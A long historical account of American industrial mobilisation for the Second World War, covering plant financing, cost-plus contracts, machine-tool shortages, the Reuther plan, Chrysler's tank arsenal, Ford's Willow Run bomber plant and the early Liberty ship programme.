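The Navy began its buildup before 1938. A 1934 law authorised 102 new ships over eight years, up to treaty limits, and gave shipyards steady work when only six private companies were building major warships. Half of the warship tonnage available in 1940 had joined the fleet since 1934. Cancian and colleagues point out that before Pearl Harbor Congress had already authorised every battleship and fleet carrier that fought in the war. Big warships take years to build, so the Navy fought in 1942 largely with ships it had ordered in the 1930s.

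The early money for aircraft came from abroad. In 1938 the British and French bought five times as many American military aircraft as the United States government did. France ordered $300 million worth of planes and engines from 1938 onwards, but only a third of them had arrived when Germany attacked in the spring of 1940. Getting from a design to large-scale production took about two years, and France had started roughly two years too late.

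The orders did more for American manufacturers than for the French air force. Aircraft firms hired workers and added floor space while their own government was buying little, and the allies paid for some new engine factories. In April 1939 Congress approved a plan to triple the Army's fleet of 2,665 aircraft, and by August the industry had $100 million in new American orders on top of the foreign ones.

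### Appropriations and Lend-Lease

After Germany attacked in the west, money stopped being the main constraint. On 16 May 1940 Roosevelt asked Congress for $896 million immediately and for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. The 50,000 figure didn't come from a military plan, and Army staff doubted that industry could reach it. Manufacturers had to wait while the services worked out how many bombers, fighters and trainers they wanted.

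The Munitions Program that the Army adopted in June was more carefully thought out. It provided $6 billion to equip 1.2 million men and to build factories that could equip four million. Planners were buying much more capacity than weapons, which matched General Thomas's idea of armament in depth. By Pearl Harbor, Congress had voted the Army more than $34 billion, more than the country had spent on the whole of the First World War.

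In June 1940 Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, but seven weeks later the secretary of war testified that his department had signed contracts for only 33 of them. Allen (1944) uses the episode in *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities*, an official study for the War Production Board, to show how long it took to settle policy and finance questions before anyone could start work.

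Foreign demand had also begun to hinder American rearmament. By the end of 1940 the Army was so short of aircraft that it halved its quotas for training pilots, and the War Department was opposing further sales abroad. From March 1941 Lend-Lease removed the allies' shortage of dollars, so their orders could keep growing even though factories were still scarce. Ordnance officers complained that these orders were even less predictable than the Army's own, which for most items had changed at least seven times in fifteen months.

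After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Roosevelt asked the services what it would take to defeat all likely enemies. The government did not add up the total until the autumn of 1941. The plan, known as the Victory Program, came to about $150 billion and was to be completed in the spring of 1944. Newspapers published the leaked plan on 4 December, three days before Pearl Harbor.

### Why firms would not build

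Officials expected private companies to pay for most of the new plant. They also underestimated how much they would need, because the Depression had left existing capacity unused. "We have idle plant and equipment as well as idle workers," the government economist Robert Nathan wrote on 31 May 1940. The National Defense Advisory Commission, a group of advisers from business, labour and farming that Roosevelt had just revived to guide the build-up, wanted to add defence orders to normal business as far as the need for speed allowed.

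Idle plants helped with steel and general metalworking, but powder works, shell-loading lines and big aircraft-engine factories had to be built. Manufacturers had good reason not to build them. Firms remembered what had happened to arms makers after 1918, and others weren't sure that there would be a war or that Roosevelt would win the November election. Hacker cites a 1940 poll in which 59 per cent of businessmen were hesitant to enter defence work.

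Tax law made the risk worse. A firm could normally deduct the cost of a factory from its taxable profits only a little each year, over the factory's physical life. If the orders stopped after four years, it would have paid tax on wartime profits without having recovered most of the plant's cost. It could claim a deduction for an abandoned plant, but only in the year it gave the plant up, when it might have no profit to offset. The Treasury offered to agree special treatment in advance if the secretary of war or the secretary of the Navy certified that a plant would be useless after the contract. The secretaries mostly refused because they had no way of knowing.

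### The five-year write-off

The Commission's lawyers proposed letting firms deduct the full cost of a defence plant over four years, their best guess at how long the emergency would last. Congress set the period at five years in the Second Revenue Act of October 1940. To qualify, a firm needed a certificate that the plant was necessary for national defence. If the emergency ended early, the firm could fit the remaining deductions into the shorter period.

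Suppose a company builds a $10 million plant that would ordinarily last twenty years, and pays illustrative tax rates of 60 per cent on extra profits during the five emergency years and 38 per cent afterwards.

| | Ordinary depreciation | Five-year write-off |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction in each of years 1 to 5 | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Tax saved in years 1 to 5 | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Tax saved in years 6 to 20 | $2.85 million | nothing |
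| Total tax saved | $4.35 million | $6 million |
| Cost not yet deducted after year 5 | $7.5 million | nothing |

The write-off saves the firm $1.65 million because it moves the deductions into the years when tax is high. The firm also gets the money sooner, which probably mattered more to a nervous board. If the plant is still useful after the war, the firm owns it outright with the cost already deducted. If the plant is worthless, the firm has recovered $6 million through lower taxes and must cover the other $4 million from its after-tax profits. A firm that made no profits would get no help.

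Congress took three months to pass the write-off, and firms waited in the meantime. Edward Stettinius, the commissioner in charge of materials, reported in July that makers of light armour plate would not start until the government had settled the rate. Part of the delay came from a draft clause that barred firms taking the write-off from substantially altering their own plants without the consent of the War or Navy Department. If the department refused, it had to buy the plant, for as little as one dollar. The Commission told the Senate that no one would invest on those terms, and the senators dropped the clause in return for certificates protecting the government's interest in plants it had indirectly paid for.

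### Plants that the government paid for

The Commission also designed the Emergency Plant Facilities contract, for firms that wanted to keep a claim on a plant without carrying the risk. The company built the plant, usually with a bank loan, and the government repaid the cost in sixty equal monthly instalments. Congress changed a century-old law so that the company could sign these payments over to its bank as security. Once repaid, the company could either buy the government's interest at cost less depreciation or hand over the plant.

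The contract separated the price of a factory from the price of its products. Otherwise, a firm could have hidden the cost of a new building in the price of its shells, and the government would have paid for a building the firm owned. Officials soon stopped using the contract but kept this separation in the later schemes.

They stopped using it because they had found a simpler arrangement. In August 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender from the Depression years, created the Defense Plant Corporation at the Commission's request. The new corporation paid for a plant or its machinery, kept the title, and leased it to a manufacturer. On the early terms, the company in the $10 million example would have put up no capital for the plant and paid rent of one dollar a year. When the emergency ended, the Army or Navy had first claim on the plant. If neither wanted it, the company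 could buy it at cost less depreciation. William Knudsen, the production commissioner and former head of General Motors, suggested an average depreciation rate of 10 per cent of the original cost a year, which would make the price $5 million after five years. If the company didn't want the plant at that price, it could try to negotiate a lower one or decline to buy.

A manufacturer was unlikely to lose money on such a lease, because the government took nearly all the risk that the plant would be useless later. This was reasonable, since only the government could decide how long the orders would last. But the terms were generous, and officials modified them. Where a plant would also serve other customers, the War Department wanted a rent high enough to recover the investment.

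Allen's study describes how officials who had assumed in the summer of 1940 that private finance would pay for new plants came to rely on public money. The corporation could vary its terms to suit each case, whereas Congress had fixed the terms of the tax scheme. Many of the plants the services wanted were also too large for one firm to finance. Late in September 1940 Knudsen announced that banks were willing to lend several times the estimated need for emergency plants. The banks may well have had the money, but the estimate was far too low.

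By mid-1943 almost $20 billion of new war capacity was complete or under construction, and about 80 per cent of it, or roughly $16 billion, was publicly financed. A count that runs to 1945 gives a total of about $26 billion and a public share nearer two thirds. By comparison, all manufacturing plant and equipment in the country had a book value, after depreciation, of about $23 billion at the end of 1939. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative scale of the new building, because the older plant had lost much of its book value while remaining in use. Even so, in about three years the country added war plant worth a large fraction of everything its manufacturers had owned. More than half of the new capacity was in industries with some peacetime use, which mattered for its value after the war.

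The Defense Plant Corporation committed more than $9 billion. The Army and Navy paid directly for most of the explosives and ammunition plants, because almost nobody would want them in peacetime. In the summer of 1940 the War Department hired Du Pont, which had nearly given up munitions after the First World War, to run a smokeless-powder plant near Louisville. Time's *War Front State of Rearmament* put the plant's cost at $30 million and its planned output at 200,000 pounds a day, more than double what the whole country then made.

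Work on 22 government-owned ordnance plants had begun by the end of 1940. Through 1942 the Army's Ordnance Department invested about $3 billion in more than 60 of them. Private companies, most with no background in munitions, ran the plants. Quaker Oats, the paint maker Sherwin-Williams and the soap maker Procter & Gamble operated plants that filled shells or bombs. The Army chose firms for their management and finances, and assumed that a competent manufacturer could learn about explosives. A shell-loading plant took nine months to build on average, while no British ordnance plant had been built in under a year.

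The Army drew much criticism for building new plants while existing ones could still produce more. The critics had a point in the short run, since steel and labour used to build a factory in 1941 did not go into ammunition that year. After Pearl Harbor the complaint became that the Army had built too little.

### Cost-plus contracts

The firms running the new plants needed contracts for goods they had never made. Under a normal fixed-price contract, a firm that underestimated its costs could ruin itself, so it would either refuse the work or quote a price high enough to cover the worst case. From July 1940 Congress let the armed services use cost-plus-a-fixed-fee contracts instead. The government repaid the firm's actual costs and added a fee agreed beforehand, usually between 4 and 7 per cent of the estimated cost.

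Take a contract with an estimated cost of $10 million and a fee of 5 per cent, or $500,000.

| Actual cost | Government pays, fixed fee | Firm's fee | Firm's fee if it were 5 per cent of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $8.5 million | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| $10 million | $10.5 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $12 million | $12.5 million | $500,000 | $600,000 |

Congress banned the arrangement in the last column, the old German kind of cost-plus contract. A fixed fee removes the reward for waste but doesn't reward saving. A company that finishes a job estimated at $10 million for $8 million saves the government $2 million, but earns the same fee as if it had spent $12 million. It may keep extra workers on the payroll in case it needs them for the next order, since the government is paying for them.

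The services accepted this because they cared more about speed. They also replaced competitive bidding with direct negotiation and paid up to 30 per cent of a contract in advance. In government-owned plants, they partly remedied the problem by paying the managing company for each unit produced. Britain paid its plant managers a flat fee, and officials in both countries thought this difference helped explain why American plants produced much more. Unit payments rewarded volume but not economy with materials. Big companies benefited most from negotiated contracts, and about 100 of them dominated the war's main orders.

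### Machine tools

The first serious bottleneck was machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal parts, such as lathes, milling machines, grinders and drills. A new factory building was of no use without them. Factories needed them to make almost every weapon, and to make more machine tools.

About 80 per cent of the machine tools in the government's own arsenals were more than 18 years old in 1939, and a senator who toured one arsenal early in 1940 compared it to a plant that had stood empty for about twenty years. In 1938, the Army had used some of its first extra money to buy special machines that its interwar studies had identified as scarce.

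The machine-tool industry was small and had come through a terrible decade. The figures below show the approximate value of machine tools shipped by American builders.

| Year | Shipments ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1932 | 20 |
| 1939 | 200 |
| 1940 | 440 |
| 1941 | 775 |
| 1942 | 1,320 |
| 1943 | 1,180 |
| 1944 | 500 |

The machine tool industry was a bottleneck even though its output rose more than sixfold in three years, because demand rose faster. Aircraft, engine, gun and tank makers all wanted machines in the same few months, and they were competing with foreign buyers who had ordered earlier.

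Machine tool builders could not expand at once. Many were family firms that made machines in small batches and depended on craftsmen who took years to train. Expanding also required machine tools, so any grinder a builder kept for itself was unavailable to an engine plant. Builders also feared what peace would bring, perhaps more than any other manufacturers, because a good lathe lasts for decades. After 1918 the government had sold off its surplus machines, and builders had to compete with their own products. A firm that doubled its shop in 1941 could reasonably expect the same thing to happen again.

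Pooled orders dealt with part of this problem. From 1941 the Defense Plant Corporation ordered large numbers of standard machines before anyone knew which factories would use them, and advanced part of the price. If it ordered 500 lathes from a builder and an aircraft firm later needed 50, the firm bought them directly from the builder and the pool order fell to 450. The corporation had to take only the lathes that no war contractor wanted. With the orders and advances, the builder could buy castings and hire apprentices months earlier than if it had waited for each customer to sign. The government ran little risk as long as demand kept growing.

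Pool orders did not shorten the time needed to train a craftsman, so tool builders also relied on longer hours and subcontracted parts to other metalworking firms. Tool shipments peaked in 1942, a year or more before munitions output did, because factories had to be equipped before they could produce arms. By 1944 shipments had fallen by more than half.

In *Machine Tools and Mass Production*, Cristiano Ristuccia and Adam Tooze compared the numbers and types of machine tools installed in the German and American metalworking industries. They found that the two countries used much the same kinds of machine in different proportions, and that by 1945 Germany had caught up with the United States both in capital per worker and in the types it used. These findings cast doubt on the idea that America won the production race by having more machine tools or better designed ones. They also cast doubt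 on the usual contrast between American mass production, on single-purpose machines that unskilled workers could run, and German workshops full of general-purpose machines and skilled men.

American arms output grew faster than the stock of machine tools, even though that stock nearly doubled during the war, while Germany relied more on adding machines. The tool shortage of 1940 and 1941 was therefore a problem of timing. Once American factories had enough machines to start, they got more out of each one, partly because of conditions Germany lacked, such as freedom from bombing.

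### Eighteen months

For most of the 1930s the Army's planners assumed that industry would need 18 months to mobilise. Knudsen gave the same figure repeatedly after he took charge of production. But many items took two to three years to reach full production, according to Hacker (2025) in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet*.

Whether the eighteen-month forecast was right depends on the starting date. Eighteen months from the Munitions Program of June 1940 ends in December 1941. On Goldsmith's figures, American factories made less than an eighth as many munitions in 1941 as in 1943, so the planners were badly wrong. Eighteen months from Pearl Harbor ends in June 1943, when general shortages were easing and many types of munitions were approaching peak production, so on that count Knudsen was nearly right. But that count leaves out the slowest part of the work, because industry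 had already been building for a year and a half before Pearl Harbor.

The target also grew. In June 1940 the Army wanted factories to support four million men by October 1941. By 1945 the country had three times that many people in uniform and had armed several allies. The planners might have come closer with a fixed target, but probably not by much. According to the Army's own history of wartime logistics, new capacity came one to two years after Congress had paid for it, and production still had to build up inside the new plants.

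### Did the interwar plans matter?

Roosevelt never put the Industrial Mobilization Plans into force as a whole. He disliked handing his powers to a single administrator, and in an election year he could not have announced a mobilization day (M-Day). The plans paid little attention to labour or to the civilian goods that a war economy needs. They made no allowance for supplying allies, although allied orders did much to start the build-up. The planners also overestimated what industry could produce, and the largest effort they considered was about twice the size of the Victory Program.

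Defenders of the interwar planning point to its lower-level work. More than 90 per cent of wartime ordnance contracts went to firms that the Army had surveyed between the wars, and Army officials estimated that their production studies had saved at least three months. Louis Johnson, the assistant secretary of war, wrote in 1940 that carrying out the programme would have been virtually impossible without the twenty years of study. The planners' ideas also reappeared in wartime price controls and in the system for dividing up scarce metals.

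The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Army had surveyed so many factories that it could hardly have placed a large ordnance contract with a competent firm it had not visited, and the services never used the allocations. Johnson was also defending his own office's work. Winchester's estimate of a year saved is better evidence, because it comes from a manufacturer and concerns one product that the firm had learned to make beforehand.

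The plans probably saved months on particular weapons and spared the Army some of the confusion of 1917. They had little effect on when mobilisation began. Roosevelt's refusal to follow them may even have helped, because M-Day would not have come until the country was at war, and by Pearl Harbor the factories had been under construction for more than a year.

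## Car makers turn to tanks and bombers

In 1941, while the government was paying for new war plants, the car industry had one of the best sales years in its history. Car factories stopped making cars within months of Pearl Harbor, but the best-known tanks and bombers came from buildings where cars had never been made, not from converted car factories as popular accounts have it.

### Business in 1941

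According to *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* (Clark, 1942), an article in Harper's Magazine, manufacturers built and sold more than 4.3 million 1941-model cars and commercial trucks. Three large companies earned more in the first nine months of 1941 than in all of 1940. C. E. Wilson, president of General Motors, later said his company had been doing its car business with its "left hand". Senator Harry Byrd complained in October that the country had produced 5,000 combat planes and five million cars in a year.

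Car makers took defence work in these years but mostly did it outside their existing car plants. A car company usually supplied managers and engineers for a new plant designed for one weapon, while its old lines went on making cars. Chrysler ran a tank arsenal for the government, Hudson ran a naval gun plant, and Ford built an aircraft-engine factory next to its River Rouge works. According to Clark, only General Motors did some real conversion before Pearl Harbor, switching a small part of its plant to anti-aircraft guns and other ordnance.

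Nobody in Washington was forcing the companies to do more. Wanek (2026) points out in *Arsenal in Transition* that Knudsen's Office of Production Management, the main production agency in 1941, had no power to make a private firm convert. The Army and Navy had not ordered enough weapons to fill the car plants. Customers wanted cars, and most car workers wanted to keep making them because they feared layoffs.

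Aircraft manufacturers also opposed Air Corps proposals to place educational orders with car firms, because they feared creating future competitors. The War Department respected their wishes until 1940. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, records that $11 million in such orders went to Ford, Chrysler and Hudson in 1941, to prepare them to make heavy bombers.

### 500 planes a day

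Walter Reuther, a former Ford toolmaker, ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers. In December 1940 his union federation sent Roosevelt his proposal, *A Program for the Utilization of the Automobile Industry for Mass Production of Defense Planes* (Reuther, 1940). He claimed that the industry could build 500 fighters a day, all of one model, after six months of preparation. He estimated that new aircraft plants would need at least 18 months.

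Reuther estimated that the car industry could build eight million cars a year at full capacity, about twice what it was making. It came near that rate for only a few months each year, when the new models came out. Nash could have built its whole output for the year to August 1940 in 49½ working days, and Dodge could have built its own in 111. Even at the height of the season, one of the four lines at Chevrolet's engine plant in Flint was idle.

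To use this capacity, he proposed that companies keep their existing machines and make new tools, dies, jigs and fixtures for them. A die is the shaped block that a press uses to form a sheet of metal, and jigs and fixtures hold a part in place while a machine works on it. Making this equipment took skilled workers, so the industry would delay its next models by six months to free 12,000 to 15,000 toolmakers and other mechanics. Each plant would make whichever parts suited its idle machines. Workers would assemble the engines in the empty Hupmobile car factory in Detroit and the planes in cheap hangars at a nearby airport. A board of nine, three each from government, management and labour, would run the scheme.

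The plan would free machines by spreading car production evenly over the year, without reducing the total number of cars made. Aircraft firms would keep making big bombers.

### Objections and verdicts

Critics attacked nearly every part of the plan. In January 1941 the research staff of Reuther's union compiled a list of their objections, including these:

- **Engines.** A car engine gave about 100 horsepower and its weight hardly mattered. A combat engine had to give well over 1,000, and every ounce counted.
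- **Forging.** Car makers' hammers struck a 12,000-pound blow, but aircraft-engine parts needed 40,000 pounds.
- **Machining.** Cutting metal took only a small part of the hours in a plane, so idle machines would save little labour.
- **Labour.** Making 500 planes a day would take a million workers.
- **Materials.** There was not enough aluminium.

Knudsen told reporters that the car factories would provide "nothing but floor space", according to Time's *Production*. When he met Reuther in March 1941, they hardly disagreed about wings and fuselages but argued about engines, because Knudsen thought only a very small percentage of the existing plant was suitable for making them. They also disagreed about whether Knudsen had promised Reuther a set of engine blueprints to study, which Reuther never got.

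On 31 March 1942, Reuther and Wilson debated Reuther's plan before about a hundred journalists. In the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), Wilson agreed that there had been some surplus capacity but said that Reuther had overstated it. The plan didn't specify the engine's horsepower, the plane's armament or whether the engine would be air-cooled or liquid-cooled, so no engineer could have estimated its cost. It also covered only one type of aircraft, while the services wanted 35 to 40.

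Wilson also called it a political plan, and Clark thinks its politics were the real obstacle. In peacetime, Chrysler and Ford would not share engineering secrets with each other, and managers saw the nine-member board as a way to put the union in charge of their factories. Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, reportedly liked the programme but warned that it came from the "wrong" source.

Reuther's target of 500 planes a day was far too high. American factories made 38,848 fighters in 1944, their best year, or about 106 a day. Reuther was asking part of one industry to reach almost five times that rate after six months. Clark, who was sympathetic, called the figure ridiculous on its face and guessed that Reuther had chosen it to get attention.

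Reuther's methods were more realistic than his production target. The industry put off new models, shared work among rival firms and refitted old machines, but mostly a year later and without the board he had proposed. If it had begun in early 1941, it would probably have had more toolmakers on arms work by Pearl Harbor, and the Army might have had some weapons a few months sooner. The Army could not have had many more aircraft, because aluminium and heavy forging hammers really were scarce.

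### The last civilian cars

The government cut car production in steps. In spring 1941 Knudsen announced that every company had agreed to make a fifth fewer 1942 models. Time's *Autos* estimated that this would release 70,000 skilled workers and 1.38 million tons of steel, nearly 2 per cent of the country's steel capacity. General Motors dropped its plans for a new 1943 model, which freed toolmakers and engineers. Later in the year Leon Henderson, the official responsible for civilian supply, ordered companies to cut output by half. The union was as upset as the companies, because its statisticians expected 100,000 to 150,000 car workers to be out of work by January.

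After Pearl Harbor, car makers had little left to negotiate. Japan was about to cut off most of America's rubber supply, so there would be few tyres for new cars. On 1 January 1942 the government froze sales of new cars. On 20 January the War Production Board, which had just replaced Knudsen's agency, ordered manufacturers to stop making cars and light trucks, and the last ones left the production lines around 10 February. Officials rationed the remaining stock to doctors, police and other essential users. According to San Jose State University, car sales averaged 3.3 million a year from 1935 to 1941, then fell to fewer than 223,000 in 1942 and 139 in 1943.

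Arms contracts quickly filled the gap. Six months into the war the industry had $14 billion in war orders, equal to three years of peacetime production. But the tank and bomber plants were well under way before the last car was finished.

### Chrysler's tank arsenal

In the summer of 1940 the government asked K. T. Keller, Chrysler's president, whether his company could make tanks. Keller said yes and asked where he could see one. On 15 August the Army signed a contract for 1,000 medium tanks and a government-owned plant just outside Detroit, which Chrysler would run.

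Within two weeks the Army dropped the tank it had ordered, because the fighting in France had shown that its gun was too small. Its replacement was the M3, which existed only on paper. The change did Chrysler little harm, as it had not yet made any tooling. Builders began preparing the ground in September and worked through a winter of knee-deep mud. On 24 April 1941, eight months after the contract, Chrysler delivered the first M3 at a ceremony where the tank fired its guns and drove through telephone poles. Volume production followed that summer.

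Chrysler made the M3 until August 1942, having already started on its successor, the M4 Sherman. The plant's output peaked at about 900 tanks in December 1942. By the end of the war Chrysler had built 22,234 tanks there, according to The American Automobile Industry in World War Two's *Detroit Tank Arsenal Photos*. That was about a quarter of all American tanks.

Engines were the weak point in tank production because the tanks used radial aircraft engines, which the air forces also wanted. Three companies each designed a substitute. Ford cut a 12-cylinder aircraft engine down to eight cylinders, and General Motors joined two diesel engines. Chrysler bolted together five of its car engines, and the result was heavy and awkward but could be made with machinery the company already had.

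Reuther complained in the 1942 debate that the three firms were duplicating each other's work and giving the Army's mechanics too many engines to learn. He wanted every medium tank to have the Ford engine, because it was simple and Ford had most of the tooling. Wilson replied that a country arming in a hurry had to try several things at once, and that the choice belonged to the Army. Both had a point, because having three engines made repairs harder, but in early 1942 the Army needed any engine that worked.

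### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant was harder to get going. In early 1941 the Army wanted car makers to produce parts for the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber designed by the aircraft firm Consolidated. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, thought Ford could make the whole aircraft. Strategos's *Willow Run* reproduces his account of how he would divide the bomber into main sections, build each on its own production line, and join them in order on a final line. He compared a Ford V-8 beside a Liberator to a garage beside a skyscraper, but believed the same principles applied to both. The plan required a new building designed around the lines, and Ford promised a bomber an hour.

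Ford's first contract, in March 1941, was for $3.4 million of bomber subassemblies. Five weeks later Ford broke ground on farmland at Willow Run, west of Detroit, where the main building eventually covered 67 acres. Nine hundred people worked day and night on the tooling. They designed more than 30,000 dies for the bomber's 1,225,000 parts, the equivalent of eight or nine car model changes, according to the Ann Arbor District Library.

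The first bomber left the plant in May 1942, but few followed that year, and newspapers began to call the place "Will It Run". According to Michigan Building Trades' *Will It Run?*, which draws on the historian Charles Hyde, the Army found only about half of the first 107 bombers acceptable.

Much of the trouble came from the dies. Ford made them from hard steel, as it did for cars. Steel dies were expensive and slow to make, but each could stamp the same part hundreds of thousands of times. Aircraft firms used soft metal dies, which wore out sooner but were quick to recast. The Army kept changing the B-24 in response to reports from combat crews, and a change to one panel could mean scrapping a steel die and waiting for another. Ford also had to spread the cost of its dies over far fewer aircraft than cars. It built fewer than 9,000 bombers at Willow Run, while Chevrolet made more than a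 million cars in a good year.

The plant was also short of workers. Ford had chosen a rural site, and most of its workers lived in or near Detroit, a long drive away at a time when the government was rationing tyres and then petrol. Ford fought plans for permanent housing nearby because, according to Hyde, Henry Ford did not want thousands of union members, most of them Democrats, voting in a Republican county. Some workers lived in dormitories, trailers and tents. Many quit after a few weeks for jobs closer to home, others went into the armed forces, and in some months more people left than Ford could hire. Most of the replacements had never worked in a factory, so instructors had to teach them riveting in classrooms on the site.

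The plant's performance improved partly because the Army began to hold back most design changes and introduce them in batches, so that Ford could build long runs of identical aircraft. Finished bombers then flew to modification centres, where mechanics made the latest changes and fitted equipment for particular theatres. This was expensive, since the mechanics tore out work that Ford's employees had just done, but it let the assembly line keep moving.

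Ford also stopped trying to make nearly everything at Willow Run. In 1943 it moved much of the work on parts and subassemblies to its other plants and to outside firms, so it had to attract fewer workers there. Finally, the workforce gained experience. Ford had delivered 1,000 bombers by November 1943, and by the middle of 1944 it was building one an hour and more than 400 a month. Employment at the plant peaked at 42,331.

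| | Chrysler's tank arsenal | Ford's Willow Run |
|---|---|---|
| First contract | August 1940 | March 1941 |
| First finished product | April 1941 | May 1942 |
| Full rate | December 1942: about 900 tanks a month | Mid-1944: a bomber an hour |
| Time from contract to full rate | 28 months | More than three years |
| Total output | 22,234 tanks | 8,685 bombers |

The bomber total includes 1,893 kits of parts that Ford sent to plants in Fort Worth and Tulsa for assembly, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Willow Run eventually succeeded, making almost half of all B-24s. But it reached its promised rate only around the time of the Normandy landings, and until then the four other B-24 factories, which aircraft firms ran, made many of the bombers.

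### What the industry converted

The car industry made its most famous weapons mostly in new buildings. Thorpe's *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* lists the industry's war plants in 1944 and marks the Buick and Dodge works in Chicago as new construction. Wanek found that manufacturers made trucks, jeeps and small war goods mostly in converted plants. Aircraft and tank production used both old and new plants, because car factories supplied parts to the new assembly plants. In 1940 the car-body makers Murray and Briggs were already preparing to make wing parts for Douglas bombers.

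**Machine tools.** Estimates of how many of the industry's tools could make arms ranged from a tenth to nearly all of them.

| Source of the estimate | Date | Share usable for war work |
|---|---|---|
| Car industry, as an engineer working for Britain recalled it | December 1940 | 10 to 15% |
| The same engineer, Alex Taub, to a congressional committee | October 1941 | 50%, and 70% in some areas |
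| Reuther, in the debate with Wilson | March 1942 | 85% |

Some of this gap came from self-interest, since companies that wanted to go on selling cars had reason to give a low figure and the union had reason to give a high one. But the two sides were also measuring different things. Reuther got his 85 per cent by comparing a list of the machines in Ford's new aircraft-engine plant with the machines in car plants. The industry's figure was the share of its own machines that could do war work. Suppose a car company has 2,000 machines and an engine plant needs 300, of which 255 are of kinds the car company already owns. The car company can then supply 85 per cent of the machines the engine plant needs, but doing so uses only 13 per cent of its own.

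People also confused the machines with the tools attached to them. A press can stamp a wing panel if it has a new die, but a die for a 1941 car door can make only that door. During the war, according to Time, Detroit feared that the War Production Board would have its car dies, worth $60 million, melted down for their nickel steel. Clark thought it was nonsense to argue over what percentage of the machinery was usable until the services said what they wanted made. Practically all of it would have been usable for making millions of trucks, but the difficulties were much greater for machine guns.

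Taub's 50 per cent is probably the best single estimate for the industry as a whole. He was an experienced car engineer and testified after the companies had begun to accept defence work in earnest, though nobody had counted the machines. The share was much higher for trucks and much lower for bombers, which needed mainly riveters and assembly fixtures.

The car industry transferred its managers and engineers almost completely to arms production, and they were probably its most valuable contribution. Keller's staff had never made a tank, but they knew how to lay out a plant, plan the order of operations, buy tools and train people new to the work. These skills also had limits, as Ford's choice of dies showed.

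Car companies already bought parts from hundreds of smaller firms and knew which ones could deliver. After Pearl Harbor they formed the Automotive Council for War Production, through which rivals shared information, according to EBSCO. Managers had called similar pooling socialism a year earlier, but they ran the council themselves.

Detroit's arms workforce reached 505,000 during the war, passing the car-making peak of 498,000 in 1941. Women and migrants from the South replaced the many younger men who went into the armed forces.

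The industry was much slower to promise a return to cars. Time's *Autos* reported Wilson's estimate, made late in the war, that by 1 January General Motors would have only 17 per cent of the machine tools it needed to make half its prewar number of cars. He wanted to dampen hopes of a quick return to civilian production, so the figure may be too pessimistic. The shortage was probably due partly to many of the old car tools being used to make arms, and partly to companies having sold, stored or rebuilt others.

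### The aircraft firms

Car makers built about 27,000, or around 10 per cent, of the roughly 300,000 aircraft that American factories made for the war. Established aircraft firms designed nearly all the types and built most of the airframes.

These firms also had to change how they worked, because until 1940 they built each aircraft largely by hand, and two planes of the same model were never quite alike. British and French money started their expansion, and the floor space of the airframe, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. The official air forces history estimates that the foreign orders brought forward the industry's peak by as much as a year. By 1942 the aircraft firms were using assembly lines too, but with softer tooling that was easier to change than Ford's.

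The next table gives American output. The aircraft figures for 1940 cover July to December, and those for 1945 cover January to August.

| Year | All military aircraft | Heavy bombers | Fighters | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 3,611 | 46 | 1,157 | 331 |
| 1941 | 18,466 | 282 | 4,036 | 4,052 |
| 1942 | 46,907 | 2,513 | 10,721 | 24,997 |
| 1943 | 84,853 | 9,574 | 23,621 | 29,497 |
| 1944 | 96,270 | 15,057 | 38,848 | 17,565 |
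| 1945 | 45,852 | 4,213 | 21,082 | 11,968 |

In January 1942 Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year. Factories delivered a little over three quarters of the aircraft and a little over half of the tanks. Tank output still grew sixfold in 1942, but it fell in 1944 because the Army needed fewer. Aircraft output took longer to build up and kept rising until 1944.

Car makers contributed much more to aircraft engines than to airframes. San Jose State University credits them with 75 per cent of wartime aircraft engines, as well as 47 per cent of machine guns and 87 per cent of aircraft bombs. Knudsen had told Reuther in March 1941 that very little of the existing car plant could make engine parts, and many car makers built engines in new buildings with new machines. But making engines meant cutting large numbers of metal parts to fine tolerances, which was the work car makers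 knew best. Airframes mostly required riveting and assembly, and aircraft firms kept their lead in that work.

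## Liberty ships and learning by repetition

Ford took more than three years to reach a bomber an hour at Willow Run, partly because nobody there had built a bomber before. Shipbuilders had a similar problem in 1941, when the United States needed a great many cargo ships quickly but had few yards and few experienced workers. By 1943 the yards were finishing three a day. Economists still use these Liberty ships as the standard example of learning by doing, the idea that making something takes less effort the more of it people have already made. The gains in productivity were large, but since the 1990s economists have re-examined the records and found other causes for a good part of them.

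### A simple ship

In 1940 Britain ordered 60 freighters from American yards to replace ships it had lost in the war. The design, from a shipbuilder in Sunderland, was simple and cheap to build. The US Maritime Commission, the federal agency for merchant shipping, adapted it to American practice and made it quicker to build. The resulting Liberty ship was 441 feet long and could carry about 10,000 tons of cargo at 11 knots.

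The Commission chose an obsolete engine, the piston steam engine. Steam turbines were more efficient, but they needed precisely cut gears, and the few companies that could make those were busy with warships. Many more firms could make piston engines. Eighteen eventually did, and their parts were interchangeable. The choice made the ships slower, but it let the Commission draw on latent capacity that was no use to the Navy.

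Builders also welded most of the hull, melting the edges of the plates together. In earlier designs, about a third of the labour went into riveting, in which workers hammer hot metal pins through holes in overlapping plates. Welding also made it easier to build the ship in large pieces. A traditional yard put a hull together plate by plate on the building way, the sloping berth from which the ship launches. Liberty yards assembled sections such as the bow on the ground nearby and lifted them into place by crane, so each ship occupied a way for less time and more people could work on it at once. At the Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore in spring 1943, workers laid one ship's keel plates on day 2, had the upper deck up by day 14, and had the hull ready to launch on day 24.

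Henry Kaiser, a contractor known for building dams, ran his West Coast yards as assembly plants and set up schools on site to train unskilled workers, according to the trade magazine Maritime Reporter (2014). His Oregon yard worked around the clock, seven days a week, and by February 1942 it was launching two ships a week. Time's *U.S. at War 10,000 x 10,000* reported that by mid-March the yard had launched 20 ships and delivered nine, and that the Kaisers planned to have 22 more slipways nearby by summer.

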